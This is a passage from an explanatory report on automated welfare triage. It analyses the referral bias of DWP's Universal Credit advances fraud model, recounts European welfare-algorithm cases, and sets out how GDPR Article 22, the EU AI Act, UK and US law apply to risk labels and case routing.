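If p is 30% and the model refers 100 requests from people aged 35 to 44, staff refuse 30 and approve 70. If people aged 55 to 65 submit the same total number of requests, the model refers 280 of them, because their referral ratio is 2.80. Their precision is 0.58 × 30%, or 17.4%, so staff refuse about 49 and approve 231. The older group therefore has about 3.3 times as many false referrals (231 ÷ 70) for the same number of requests.

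| Group (comparator) | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | False-referral ratio if p = 10% | If p = 20% | If p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 (35 to 44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 (35 to 44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Aged 45 to 54 (35 to 44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55 to 65 (35 to 44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
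| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The formula gives false referrals per request rather than per honest request, but the two rates are close when fraud is uncommon. The assumed precision also makes little difference for most groups. People aged 55 to 65 have about three times as many false referrals per request as the comparator in every column, and non-UK nationals have more than twice as many.

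People who reported an illness had fewer than half as many false referrals as people who didn't. DWP warns that a reported illness isn't the same as a disability in law, but on this evidence the model doesn't burden sick claimants the way a complexity label might.

#### Ratios that move in the same direction

DWP regards the two ratios as consistent when both are above one or both are below one. It reasons that a group with more fraudulent requests should have more referrals, and more of those referrals should be correct. The results for couples were a "good" outcome by this test because both of their ratios are below one.

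The test uses only the direction of the differences, and their sizes are very different. The model referred couples 83% as often as single claimants, but a couple's referral was only 24% as likely to end in refusal. For the same number of requests, staff therefore refused about a fifth as many referred requests from couples. If precision is 30% for single claimants, it is about 7% for couples, so 93 of every 100 referred couples were cleared. If precision for single claimants is above about 21%, couples have more false referrals per request than single claimants, even though the model refers them less often.

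A gap in average precision doesn't prove that the model applies a harsher standard to couples. If organised fraudsters nearly always pose as single people and their requests are easy to spot, those requests would raise the average precision for single claimants, even if borderline requests from couples and single people were equally likely to be fraudulent. DWP could test this by comparing precision for requests that scored just above the threshold. Until it does, the gap is a reason to investigate, and a "good" rating discourages DWP from doing so.

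The test also counts the results for non-UK nationals as a problem, which is debatable. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is almost the same for UK and non-UK nationals, and many people would call that fair. But an honest non-UK applicant is more than twice as likely to face a check as an honest UK applicant. The equation in the first part of this section implies that both can be true. DWP has to decide whether equal precision or equal chances of a check for honest applicants matters more for a loan that people need quickly.

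DWP did accept that the results for non-UK nationals and people over 45 needed further action, and it promised to retrain the model. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, had already described some evidence of bias towards older claimants, and that DWP was running a weekly fairness analysis because of it.

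Retraining may not be enough. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the heavily redacted transparency record for the tool, confirms that the model learns from historical outcomes. If most of those outcomes come from requests that an earlier version referred, the new version will carry over the old one's pattern of referrals. The random low-risk cases help because they include people the old version would not have referred.

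#### Whether nationality is an input

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, examined whether the model discriminates by nationality. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepted, partly on the basis of classified information, that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model, and it took no further action.

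That assurance is compatible with a referral ratio of 2.27, just as the wage-record rule affected newcomers without using information about where they came from. IMA went further and concluded that EU citizens covered by the withdrawal agreements face no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. DWP's table can't disprove this because it groups them with other non-UK nationals, but the absence of an input can't establish it either. A direct test would need a separate referral ratio and precision figure for EU citizens.

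#### What DWP counts as correct

In these tables, a referral is "correct" if staff refused the advance. But a refusal isn't proof of fraud, because an honest applicant may miss the call or be unable to prove her identity by phone. If this happens more often to non-UK nationals, the true precision of their referrals is lower than reported and their false-referral ratio is higher.

Suppose staff refuse 30 of every 100 referred requests in both groups, but five of the 30 refusals among non-UK nationals go to honest people whose documents couldn't be checked in time. The table would show a precision of 30% for both groups, although the real figure for non-UK nationals would be 25%.

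When someone made several requests in the year, DWP picked one at random for the analysis. If staff wrongly refused a woman on Monday and approved her on Thursday, the analysis might include only Monday's request and count it as a correct referral. Keeping one request per person is reasonable for a statistical test, but it hides repeated checks on the same claimant.

DWP argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a group's high referral ratio can't be used to judge the honesty of the real people in it. This is a fair point, because a criminal who uses a 60-year-old's stolen identity will appear in the data as a 60-year-old. Stolen identities would explain why the model refers many requests in older people's names, but they wouldn't explain why staff then approve so many of those requests.

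#### The characteristics DWP couldn't test

Age was the only protected characteristic in the analysis, meaning the only one on which UK equality law prohibits discrimination. Nationality, couple status and reported illness aren't legally equivalent to race, marriage or disability. DWP asks claimants about those protected characteristics and others, but answering is optional. DWP requires usable answers from at least 70% of a group, and fewer than 70% of the people the model rated as high risk gave them.

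The 70% rule has a sound statistical basis, since people who answer may differ from those who don't. But it also lets DWP keep using a model without knowing whether the model refers, for example, Black claimants more often than white ones. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes evidence from Amnesty International warning that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP could at least ask a random sample of referred claimants about characteristics such as race after staff have decided their requests, when the answers can't affect the result.

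Few figures have been published so far. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. That wording is consistent with the advances model, which sends requests to staff for a check before payment. DWP would find it harder to give the same answer if asked about referrals "for review".

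#### The 2.9 claim

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent advances than a random sample. It describes the sample as a combination of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this means that half the sample is high risk, the 2.9 figure is impossible.

If precision is 20%, the 50 high-risk requests in a sample of 100 would include about ten fraudulent ones. Even if the 50 low-risk requests included none, the sample's fraud rate would be 10%, and the model would be only twice as effective. The ratio can't exceed two at any level of precision. For it to reach 2.9, high-risk requests must make up no more than about 34% of the sample, either by number or after weighting.

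DWP most likely sampled both categories at the same rate, such as 1% of the high-risk requests and 1% of the low-risk ones, so that the sample would resemble the full set of requests. It might instead have taken equal numbers from each category and weighted them afterwards. In either case, 2.9 would be the ratio of the model's precision to the fraud rate among all requests, which is a sensible measure of how well the model targets checks.

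On that reading, the published tables show that the model referred people aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. The older group made up only 0.1% of the data, so this ratio is a poor guide to how the model will treat older people in future. But no group's referral rate can exceed 100%, so the model referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44. Because that is the largest age group and the next-highest ratio is 2.80, the overall referral rate was at most about 4%.

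If 4% of requests contain fraud at 2.9 times the average rate, they contain 11.6% of all the fraud, so the model would catch no more than about an eighth of the fraudulent requests that staff would recognise if they checked everything. That can still be useful, since checking the same number of requests at random would catch only 4%. But readers could easily take "three times more effective" to mean that the model finds most of the fraud.

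On the same reading, an assumed precision of 30% seems too high. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, out of £0.8 billion paid. The top of that range is 7.5% of the money paid, and 2.9 times 7.5% is about 22%. This calculation is rough because it mixes money with numbers of requests, but the 10% and 20% columns in the earlier table are probably more realistic.

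In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the MPs who scrutinise government spending, DWP's most senior official explains that DWP has no formal random programme for measuring how many advance requests are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025). Yet a sample that resembles all requests should allow at least a rough estimate. Perhaps the sample is too small, or DWP considers a quick decision by one member of staff too weak a basis for an official statistic. If so, the 2.9 figure has the same weakness.

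#### Savings and delay

Schofield put the model's direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* gives an estimate of £4.4 million since May 2022. Trendall reports that DWP wouldn't say whether the savings exceed what it has spent on the tool.

DWP has weak evidence for its further claim that the model helped to more than halve advances fraud. It estimated this fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and other controls were in place throughout. The model may deter some fraudsters, but nobody has measured that effect.

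DWP's best reply is that the checks delay honest claimants only briefly. Requests that the model rated high-risk and staff then approved had a median delay of one day, while requests that no fraud control had flagged were paid the same day. DWP's other fraud controls cause the same delay. The short delay and the final human decision make the model much less harmful than a system that suspends payments for months, and having three times as many false referrals is easier to defend when each one typically delays payment by a day.

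However, the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were. Up to half of these claimants may have waited more than a day, and a four-day wait would matter to someone who has run out of food. The median also covers only people whom staff approved, so it leaves out honest claimants whom staff wrongly refused, and their delay was the longest.

If overall precision was 20%, DWP made about 28,000 false referrals alongside the 7,000 refusals. It would have delayed four honest people for each request it refused, and saved roughly £700 at most per refusal. Some readers will find this reasonable because the delay is only one day. It is harder to justify for claimants aged 55 to 65, among whom nearly twice as many honest people would be delayed per refusal.

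DWP has since sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in a letter dated 10 July, which the Public Accounts Committee published on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). According to Trendall's April article, the assessment was expected to give details of the retraining. To show that retraining worked, DWP would need new ratios for each group and the model's actual precision, because a retrained model could narrow the gap in referrals by checking more people aged 35 to 44.

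IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is testing a similar model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making all the decisions. A referral ratio of 2.80 would be much more serious there because these reviews can take longer. The Bristol woman's first review lasted 11 months.

### Bias that came back in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to remove bias before using a model on real people. Its Smart Check system was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the system in 2025.

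The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. In early tests, it still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less, and the gap largely disappeared in the tests.

The city then ran a pilot in 2023 on roughly 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam ended the project after spending about half a million euros.

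Reweighting had corrected the model for the groups and past cases that the developers tested. That didn't guarantee the same result for new applicants or other groups, and because the pilot was fairly small, some of the change may have been due to chance. Amsterdam's most useful decision was to test the model on live applications and be willing to abandon it.

Rotterdam used a cruder model to detect welfare fraud. It ranked people using 315 inputs, including age, gender and ability in Dutch, so some of the unequal treatment was built in directly. The city stopped using the model in 2021, and Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained it and published their analysis in 2023.

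A Swedish case shows the value of random checks. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed data on more than 6,000 people whom the social insurance agency had investigated in 2017 over a benefit for parents of sick children. The agency had selected some of them at random, so the journalists could compare groups fairly. They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than others. Without the random cases, the agency could have attributed the whole disparity to higher rates of error in these groups' claims.

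### Choosing whom to review when staff are scarce

Unequal referrals matter most when an office can review only a few cases. Agencies often try to improve the model, but they can also hire more reviewers. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo compared the two options in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), using German data on people at risk of long-term unemployment. They found that enabling an office to screen more people often does more good than a modest gain in accuracy.

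The study is about offering help, where reaching more people does little harm. Expanding review capacity does more harm when the review is a fraud check, because most of the additional people will have nothing wrong with their cases. It is more clearly useful for urgency and need labels, and for proposed refusals, where each extra review gives someone another chance of getting money they are owed.

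Another option is to make the choice partly random. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that allocating a scarce resource fairly often requires some randomness. If every decision follows the same score, the same people can lose every time because of small differences that the model may have got wrong.

Their argument is about distributing benefits, but it also applies to burdens. The office that could review 5,000 cases set its cutoff at 0.62. A household at 0.63 isn't meaningfully riskier than one at 0.61, yet it would face review every time the model ran. The office could instead review everyone above 0.70 and fill the remaining places by lottery from cases between 0.55 and 0.70. It would find slightly fewer faults, because the lowest-scoring cases in that band are a little less risky, but the plumber whose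 irregular income always puts him at 0.63 would sometimes avoid review.

A lottery won't help if the score is unfair to the self-employed, since the score would still put too many of them in the band. A lottery also wouldn't stop the office from drawing the same person twice in three months. To prevent that, the software that builds the queue has to enforce a minimum gap between reviews. DWP already had a six-month rule when it reviewed the woman in Bristol too soon.

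## When the law requires a human decision

Most legal safeguards, such as notice, reasons and a hearing, apply when an agency decides whether someone gets a benefit. If software refers a plumber for review every year and the agency keeps finding that he qualifies, he may never have anything to appeal. The agency can argue that a routing label is only preparation for the decision about his benefit. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the country and, often, on what happens to labelled cases in practice.

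### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automated processing includes both simple hand-written rules and profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, finances or reliability.

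The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's chances of repaying a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

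The CJEU set three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On those facts, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

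The Court also considered the argument that a score is only a preparatory act. If the Court accepted this, Article 22 wouldn't apply to SCHUFA, even though its score largely determined the bank's decision. The bank couldn't explain the score to the applicant because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment fits most closely where a contractor or national body scores claimants and a local office acts on the scores. A benefits agency that runs its own model can argue that its situation is different, because the Court's concern about a gap in protection arose from a case with three parties. Such an agency both produces the score and decides the claim, so it has all the information and can't blame anyone else for the result. But the Court's broad definition of a decision doesn't depend on the number of parties, and it would be odd if an agency could avoid Article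 22 by bringing its scoring in-house.

### A referral and a refusal

The earlier tool whose referrals were false seven times out of eight selects cases fully automatically. But staff clear most of the people it refers, so its score doesn't determine who gets the benefit the way SCHUFA's score determined who got a loan. The referral therefore probably doesn't meet the test as a decision about eligibility.

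A referred claimant has a better argument about the delay, because the decision to make her wait may be fully automated even if a caseworker decides whether she gets the money. She would still have to show that the delay affects her about as seriously as a legal decision would. Two months without money for rent could meet that test, but a one-day delay to an advance probably wouldn't. The SCHUFA judgment concerned refused loans, so it doesn't settle whether a delay is serious enough.

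A label can also become a decision when staff routinely follow it. Polish counsellors so rarely changed the computer's profiles that an unemployed person could plausibly argue that the computer made the decision. This argument applies even if the profiles are accurate, since counsellors can draw strongly on accurate profiles too. An agency therefore has a legal reason to track how often the outcomes of labelled cases match their labels.

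A fast-track refusal is much easier to classify. If software reads the cashier's payslips, calculates that she is over the income limit and sends a refusal that nobody has examined, the refusal meets all three conditions. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the cashier doesn't object. The agency needs one of three exceptions: a contract that makes the automated decision necessary, explicit consent, or a law that authorises the decision.

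Welfare benefits aren't normally contracts, and someone who needs money for food can't freely refuse consent, so in practice the agency needs a law that authorises it to decide by computer. That law must also provide safeguards, including at least the right to get a person to intervene, to give one's side and to challenge the result. The agency has to use sound statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and guard against discrimination. The rules are stricter if the decision uses health data.

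Article 22 also covers automatic approvals, because they have legal effects too, and an approval that overlooks the cashier's childcare costs is partly a refusal. An agency that wants to automate only approvals should still check that a law authorises it to do so.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates a system according to its intended purpose, before the system has affected anyone. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Systems that only follow rules written by people generally fall outside the Act. A trained model that refers cashiers with irregular wages could therefore be subject to the Act, while the 10% income rule could not, even though the two have much the same effect.

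The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this list to several kinds of triage.

| What the system does | The Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Flags benefit applications for investigation of possible errors or fraud | High-risk |
| Assesses applications for income support and puts them in order | High-risk |
| Divides limited home-care hours among eligible people | High-risk |
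| Only identifies which office or person should assess an application | Outside the high-risk category |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
| Translates applications | Exempt |

The Commission includes fraud flags because they can lead to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. If that view holds, an agency can't avoid the Act by describing a risk label as preparation or by pointing out that a caseworker takes over afterwards. The Commission states explicitly that human involvement doesn't by itself change a system's classification. However, the Commission's guidelines are a draft, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

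#### The exceptions

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it is intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The European Commission interprets each of these exemptions narrowly. Sorting documents into fixed folders is a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking the information probably isn't. Looking up the relevant law for a caseworker is preparatory, but recommending how to decide the case isn't.

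A European version of Michigan's case reader might not qualify for the exception for improving finished work. The Commission accepts tools that flag errors in a completed decision, but says that the improvement shouldn't change anyone's rights or economic position. A tool that leads staff to cut a monthly benefit from $440 to $340 clearly changes the recipient's economic position. The exception for detecting patterns might fit better, but only if the agency used the tool to study completed decisions and a person properly reviewed any discrepancy before changing a decision.

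None of the exceptions is available if the system profiles people, so most models that predict error, fraud or need from a claimant's circumstances cannot use them. But the profiling rule only matters if the system is on the high-risk list. A system that produces a complexity label used only to assign a caseworker is not on the list, even if it evaluates the claimant's health to produce that label.

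That gives agencies a reason to describe a complexity label as case allocation. The description would be fair if queues were equally long for all caseworkers. But if specialists have much longer queues, the label also affects when people get their money, and the Commission cites timing as one reason for treating prioritisation as high-risk. Its draft doesn't address a system that both allocates cases and affects their timing without assessing eligibility. However, the Commission says that components count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so an agency shouldn't be able to avoid the high-risk classification by separating the scoring from the queue.

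Another of the European Commission's examples, from its discussion of immigration software, is too lenient for benefits. The Commission suggests that a tool that spots incomplete forms and returns them to applicants could qualify as narrow and procedural. Hundreds of thousands of Americans lost Medicaid coverage because systems required forms that the state didn't need. If an agency closes a case when a form isn't returned, a procedural task can decide whether someone gets a benefit.

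The company or agency that supplies the system decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning and register the exempt system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified the registration requirement but kept it.

#### Oversight and dates

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the result. Home care assessors in Australia can change the answers but not the funding level, which would be hard to reconcile with these requirements if the tool fell under the Act.

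Article 26 adds duties for the agency that uses the system, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). The list doesn't mention time, but an agency would struggle to show that it supports a caseworker who has 36 minutes for a case that needs 90.

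In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act, by focusing on the suppliers of AI, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This is a serious weakness for public benefits, because a supplier can include a warning and an override button but doesn't set the agency's weekly targets.

Oversight of a routing label also has to come early enough for someone to move the case while it is still in the queue. A caseworker who opens the file after eight weeks can disregard the label when she decides the claim, but the applicant has already waited those eight weeks.

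These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The Act generally applies to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a triage model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout.

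The 2026 amendments also allow agencies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. The permission comes with tight security and deletion rules. It doesn't require agencies to look for bias if they only use a system.

### The UK after the 2025 changes

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's post-Brexit version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22 prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means unless an exception applied. Organisations may now generally make such decisions if they tell the person about them and let her make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. The prohibition, with its exceptions, now applies mainly to decisions that use especially sensitive data, including health data.

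A decision is solely automated under the new rules if it has no meaningful human involvement. When judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. The UK's data protection regulator explained meaningful involvement before the Act, in its guidance on AI and data protection. Under that guidance, reviewers need real influence over the result, including the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They must weigh the recommendation and consider other relevant information rather than apply it routinely.

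By that standard, an office can't claim meaningful involvement in decisions that its caseworkers sign but have no time to examine. DWP has a stronger case with its model for Universal Credit advances, because staff review the evidence without seeing the model's label and so can't simply follow it.

An older provision, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, permits DWP to use computers to make decisions and the determinations that lead to them. The barristers' magazine Counsel interprets the section as presuming that a human is responsible for operating the computer, and suggests that fully automated decisions with limited oversight may breach it. Even so, the section makes it hard to argue that a benefit decision is unlawful merely because a computer made it. In March 2025, a minister told Parliament that DWP's automations had handled 44.46 million claims.

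General public law also requires officials to use any discretion they have, so a manager who told caseworkers always to follow a risk label could be acting unlawfully even if the caseworkers read every file. Public bodies must consider equality when they design their processes, and counsel argues that DWP will struggle to show that it has done this if it can't explain how a decision was made.

DWP's housing benefit checks resemble the arrangement in the SCHUFA case. DWP gives every recipient a risk score and sends councils a list of people to review. UK courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, which was decided after Brexit, but they may take it into account. Even if they did, a claimant would need to show that councils usually act on the score in a way that seriously affects people, and don't just open a file and close it without further action.

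### The US

No single American law is equivalent to Article 22, so claimants rely on the Constitution, each programme's rules and, in some places, state law.

#### Hearings

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to offer people a hearing before it stopped their welfare payments. A recipient must get notice of the reasons and a chance to speak and question witnesses. An impartial decision-maker must then rely on the evidence and the legal rules. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Court wanted eligible people to keep receiving assistance without interruption.

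*Goldberg* applies most directly when a label stops payments that someone already receives. If an agency suspends welfare as soon as a model flags a household and investigates afterwards, the household loses the money before any hearing. *Goldberg* applies much less clearly to a label that delays a new application, because the Supreme Court has never held that applicants have the same constitutional protection as recipients, although many lower courts have extended it to them.

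The Court also limited *Goldberg* six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, when it allowed the government to end disability insurance payments without a prior hearing. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss, the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

Ho and colleagues apply this test to software. They argue that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process, because an agency can't know the risk of a wrongful loss unless it measures how often people and machines get cases wrong. This is a legal argument rather than a court ruling. It is useful because it applies to the criteria themselves. A hearing can restore one child's Medicaid but may leave the faulty household test in place for everyone else.

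#### Merit staffing

Federal law reserves certain benefits functions for merit staff, public employees the state hires and promotes on ability rather than political connections. In SNAP, for example, state merit staff must certify that households qualify. A private contractor can supply the software but can't certify households.

These rules developed alongside the benefits programmes and are hard to apply to software. According to Ho and colleagues, federal rules require merit staff to make benefits decisions but also require states to outsource technology, which leaves states unsure how much of a decision they may automate. One state claimed that its system had learned all the eligibility rules on its own and cleared a huge backlog in a month, but it is hard to say who decided those cases.

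States also have to meet deadlines. During the pandemic, unemployment agencies received up to 33 times as many claims as normal. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42% from 2020 to 2021. Ho and colleagues describe a choice between missing the deadlines and breaking the staffing rules.

Merit staffing rules specify who decides, so a civil servant can satisfy them without examining the case. They constrain triage even less, because software can set the order of the files while merit staff still make every determination.

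#### Federal guidance and New York's law

The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) came closest to treating a routing label as important in itself. Its plan for states' use of AI in the benefits it funds, such as Medicaid, presumed that triaging cases before assigning them to caseworkers affects people's rights or safety (HHS, 2024). The European Commission's draft is narrower, leaving pure case allocation outside the high-risk category.

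But the plan's recommendations were never mandatory, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. That April, the White House budget office replaced the accompanying memorandum with M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. States can still use the 2024 plan as advice, but it isn't current federal policy.

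M-25-21 binds federal agencies, such as the Social Security Administration, but not the states that run SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects. A federal agency could therefore argue that the principal basis for a decision is its caseworkers' review, not the triage label that led to the review.

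New York's LOADinG Act came closer to a direct requirement. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2024 barred state agencies from using automated decision systems to deliver public assistance without continuing, meaningful human review. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the act and shifted its focus towards employment tools and an inventory of AI systems, so the original review requirement may no longer protect claimants.

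### A disabled applicant who waits eight weeks

Suppose a disabled man applies for help with living costs. Software labels his case complex, partly because of his medical records, and sends it to a specialist team that takes eight weeks instead of the usual two. A specialist reads his file carefully and approves the claim in full. The label delayed the decision by six weeks, but he has no refusal to appeal.

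| Rules | Would they help him? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly, if six extra weeks count as a significant effect |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, once it applies, if the label does more than choose a caseworker |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Possibly, on the same question about the wait |
| US due process | Probably not, since he is a new applicant and won |
| US merit staffing | No, if the specialist is a merit employee |
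| SNAP deadline | Yes, since the usual limit is 30 days |
| Medicaid deadline for disability claims | No, since the limit is 90 days |

Under the European and British rules, his best argument is that the software alone decided how long he would wait. The specialist's careful work doesn't weaken this argument, because she had no part in the routing. If he can show that the wait was a significant decision, the use of his health data triggers the stricter rules in both places. The agency would reply that he got everything he asked for and that a person made the only decision that mattered. Neither side has a clearly winning argument.

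The American deadlines are much simpler to apply. After eight weeks, a SNAP office would be 26 days past its 30-day deadline, unless he had caused the delay himself. He wouldn't need to know whether or how software had labelled his case. But if he had applied for Medicaid on the basis of disability, the same wait would be within the limit, and the agency could leave him in the slow queue for another month.

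The UK has no equivalent fixed limit for many benefits, so he would have to argue that the delay was unreasonable. In 2015 the High Court found that DWP had acted unlawfully in two disability benefit cases, but those claimants had waited roughly 10 and 13 months, so an eight-week wait would make a far weaker case.

Discrimination law may help a disabled applicant more than any rule about automation. If disabled applicants routinely wait four times as long as others, the agency may have to justify the difference under the UK's Equality Act or the Americans with Disabilities Act, whether the label comes from a model, a checklist or a clerk. The agency might succeed, since some disability claims need specialist evidence, but it would struggle more to explain why an applicant whose medical records were complete on the first day had to wait for a specialist at all. To bring a discrimination claim,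 though, the applicant would need to know how long everyone else had waited.

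## What claimants and the public are told about the criteria

If the disabled applicant who waited eight weeks gets only a letter approving his claim, he can't object to the complexity label, because he doesn't know it exists. Even if he suspected it, he couldn't tell whether his medical records, a missing form or a bad rule had put him in the slow queue.

An agency can tell people that software sent a case to full review, why it did so, which criteria it used and how well those criteria work. Different people need different amounts of this information. In the table, an auditor is anyone with authority to inspect the system, such as an audit office, a regulator or a court's expert.

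| | Claimant | Reviewer | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That software routed the case | Straight away | At the latest, after a provisional decision | A log of every case | How many cases, and how long they wait |
| Why | The facts in her own file | The same facts, with the documents | The reason or score for each case | The common reasons |
| Which criteria | The relevant rule in plain words | The rule and its known weaknesses | Everything, including thresholds and code | Data sources, purposes and most rules |
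| How well they work | How often such checks find nothing wrong | Precision for that kind of flag | The data to recalculate every figure | Precision, false referrals and delays, by group |

Agencies can't substitute published descriptions of their models for letters to claimants, or the reverse. A cashier can't learn from a published description that her payslips disagree with her employer's records. If the agency explains the problem only in a letter to her, charities can't see that the same rule flags thousands of shop workers. Agencies can also defend withholding information from the public much more easily if an auditor has seen it.

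### Whether publishing criteria helps people cheat

Agencies usually defend secrecy by arguing that revealing what triggers a review also reveals how to avoid one. DWP used this argument in 2024 to withhold a fairness analysis of its model for Universal Credit advances. According to Public Law Project, a legal charity, DWP was concerned that publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". The concern has some basis. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) notes that in 2019 DWP found people sharing advice on social media about how to commit advances fraud.

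Disclosing a criterion helps fraudsters more when the fact behind it is easy to change. Claimants can choose what to type in a free-text box or when to submit a form. If an agency announced that applications sent at 3 a.m. go to review, fraudsters would apply at another time, and the rule would catch only honest people who work nights. The case for secrecy is strongest for criteria like this. But a criterion that is so easy to avoid is also weak evidence of fraud, so the agency should ask whether to use it at all.

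Other facts are hard to fake. To change her wage record, the cashier would need her employer to file false figures with the state. An agency that announces it compares payslips with wage records therefore gives her little help in cheating, and may encourage her to report her income carefully. Publishing the exact threshold is riskier because, under the 10% rule, someone whose wage record shows $1,800 a month could report $1,625 and avoid the check. An agency could reasonably publish the comparison but withhold the percentage.

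Claimants can't change their age, their country of birth or whether they claimed a benefit in 2019, so publishing these criteria gives an honest person nothing to manipulate. These criteria are also the most likely to raise questions of discrimination. Someone using a false identity, however, can pick a convenient date of birth. Currie and Spring quote the National Audit Office's explanation that fraudsters are more likely to say they are over 25 because the payment is higher. Verifying identity addresses this problem better than hiding the criterion from everyone.

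The argument for secrecy applies only to information that would help someone avoid a check, such as exact thresholds, weights or trigger words. It doesn't justify withholding the number of referrals, the length of the wait or the share of referrals in which staff find nothing wrong. A fraudster who learns that 80% of referrals are false still doesn't know how to avoid being referred.

Publishing error rates for particular groups is a little riskier, because a fraudster who saw that DWP's model seldom refers people who report an illness might try reporting one. But the pattern doesn't prove that the model uses illness as an input, and DWP was willing to publish its referral ratios for 2024–25 after withholding the earlier analysis.

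### The UK record with 17 missing answers

In December 2025 DWP published a transparency record for the advances model, using a standard government form. In 17 fields, it wrote only that it had withheld the information under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts information whose release would harm an agency's ability to enforce the law.

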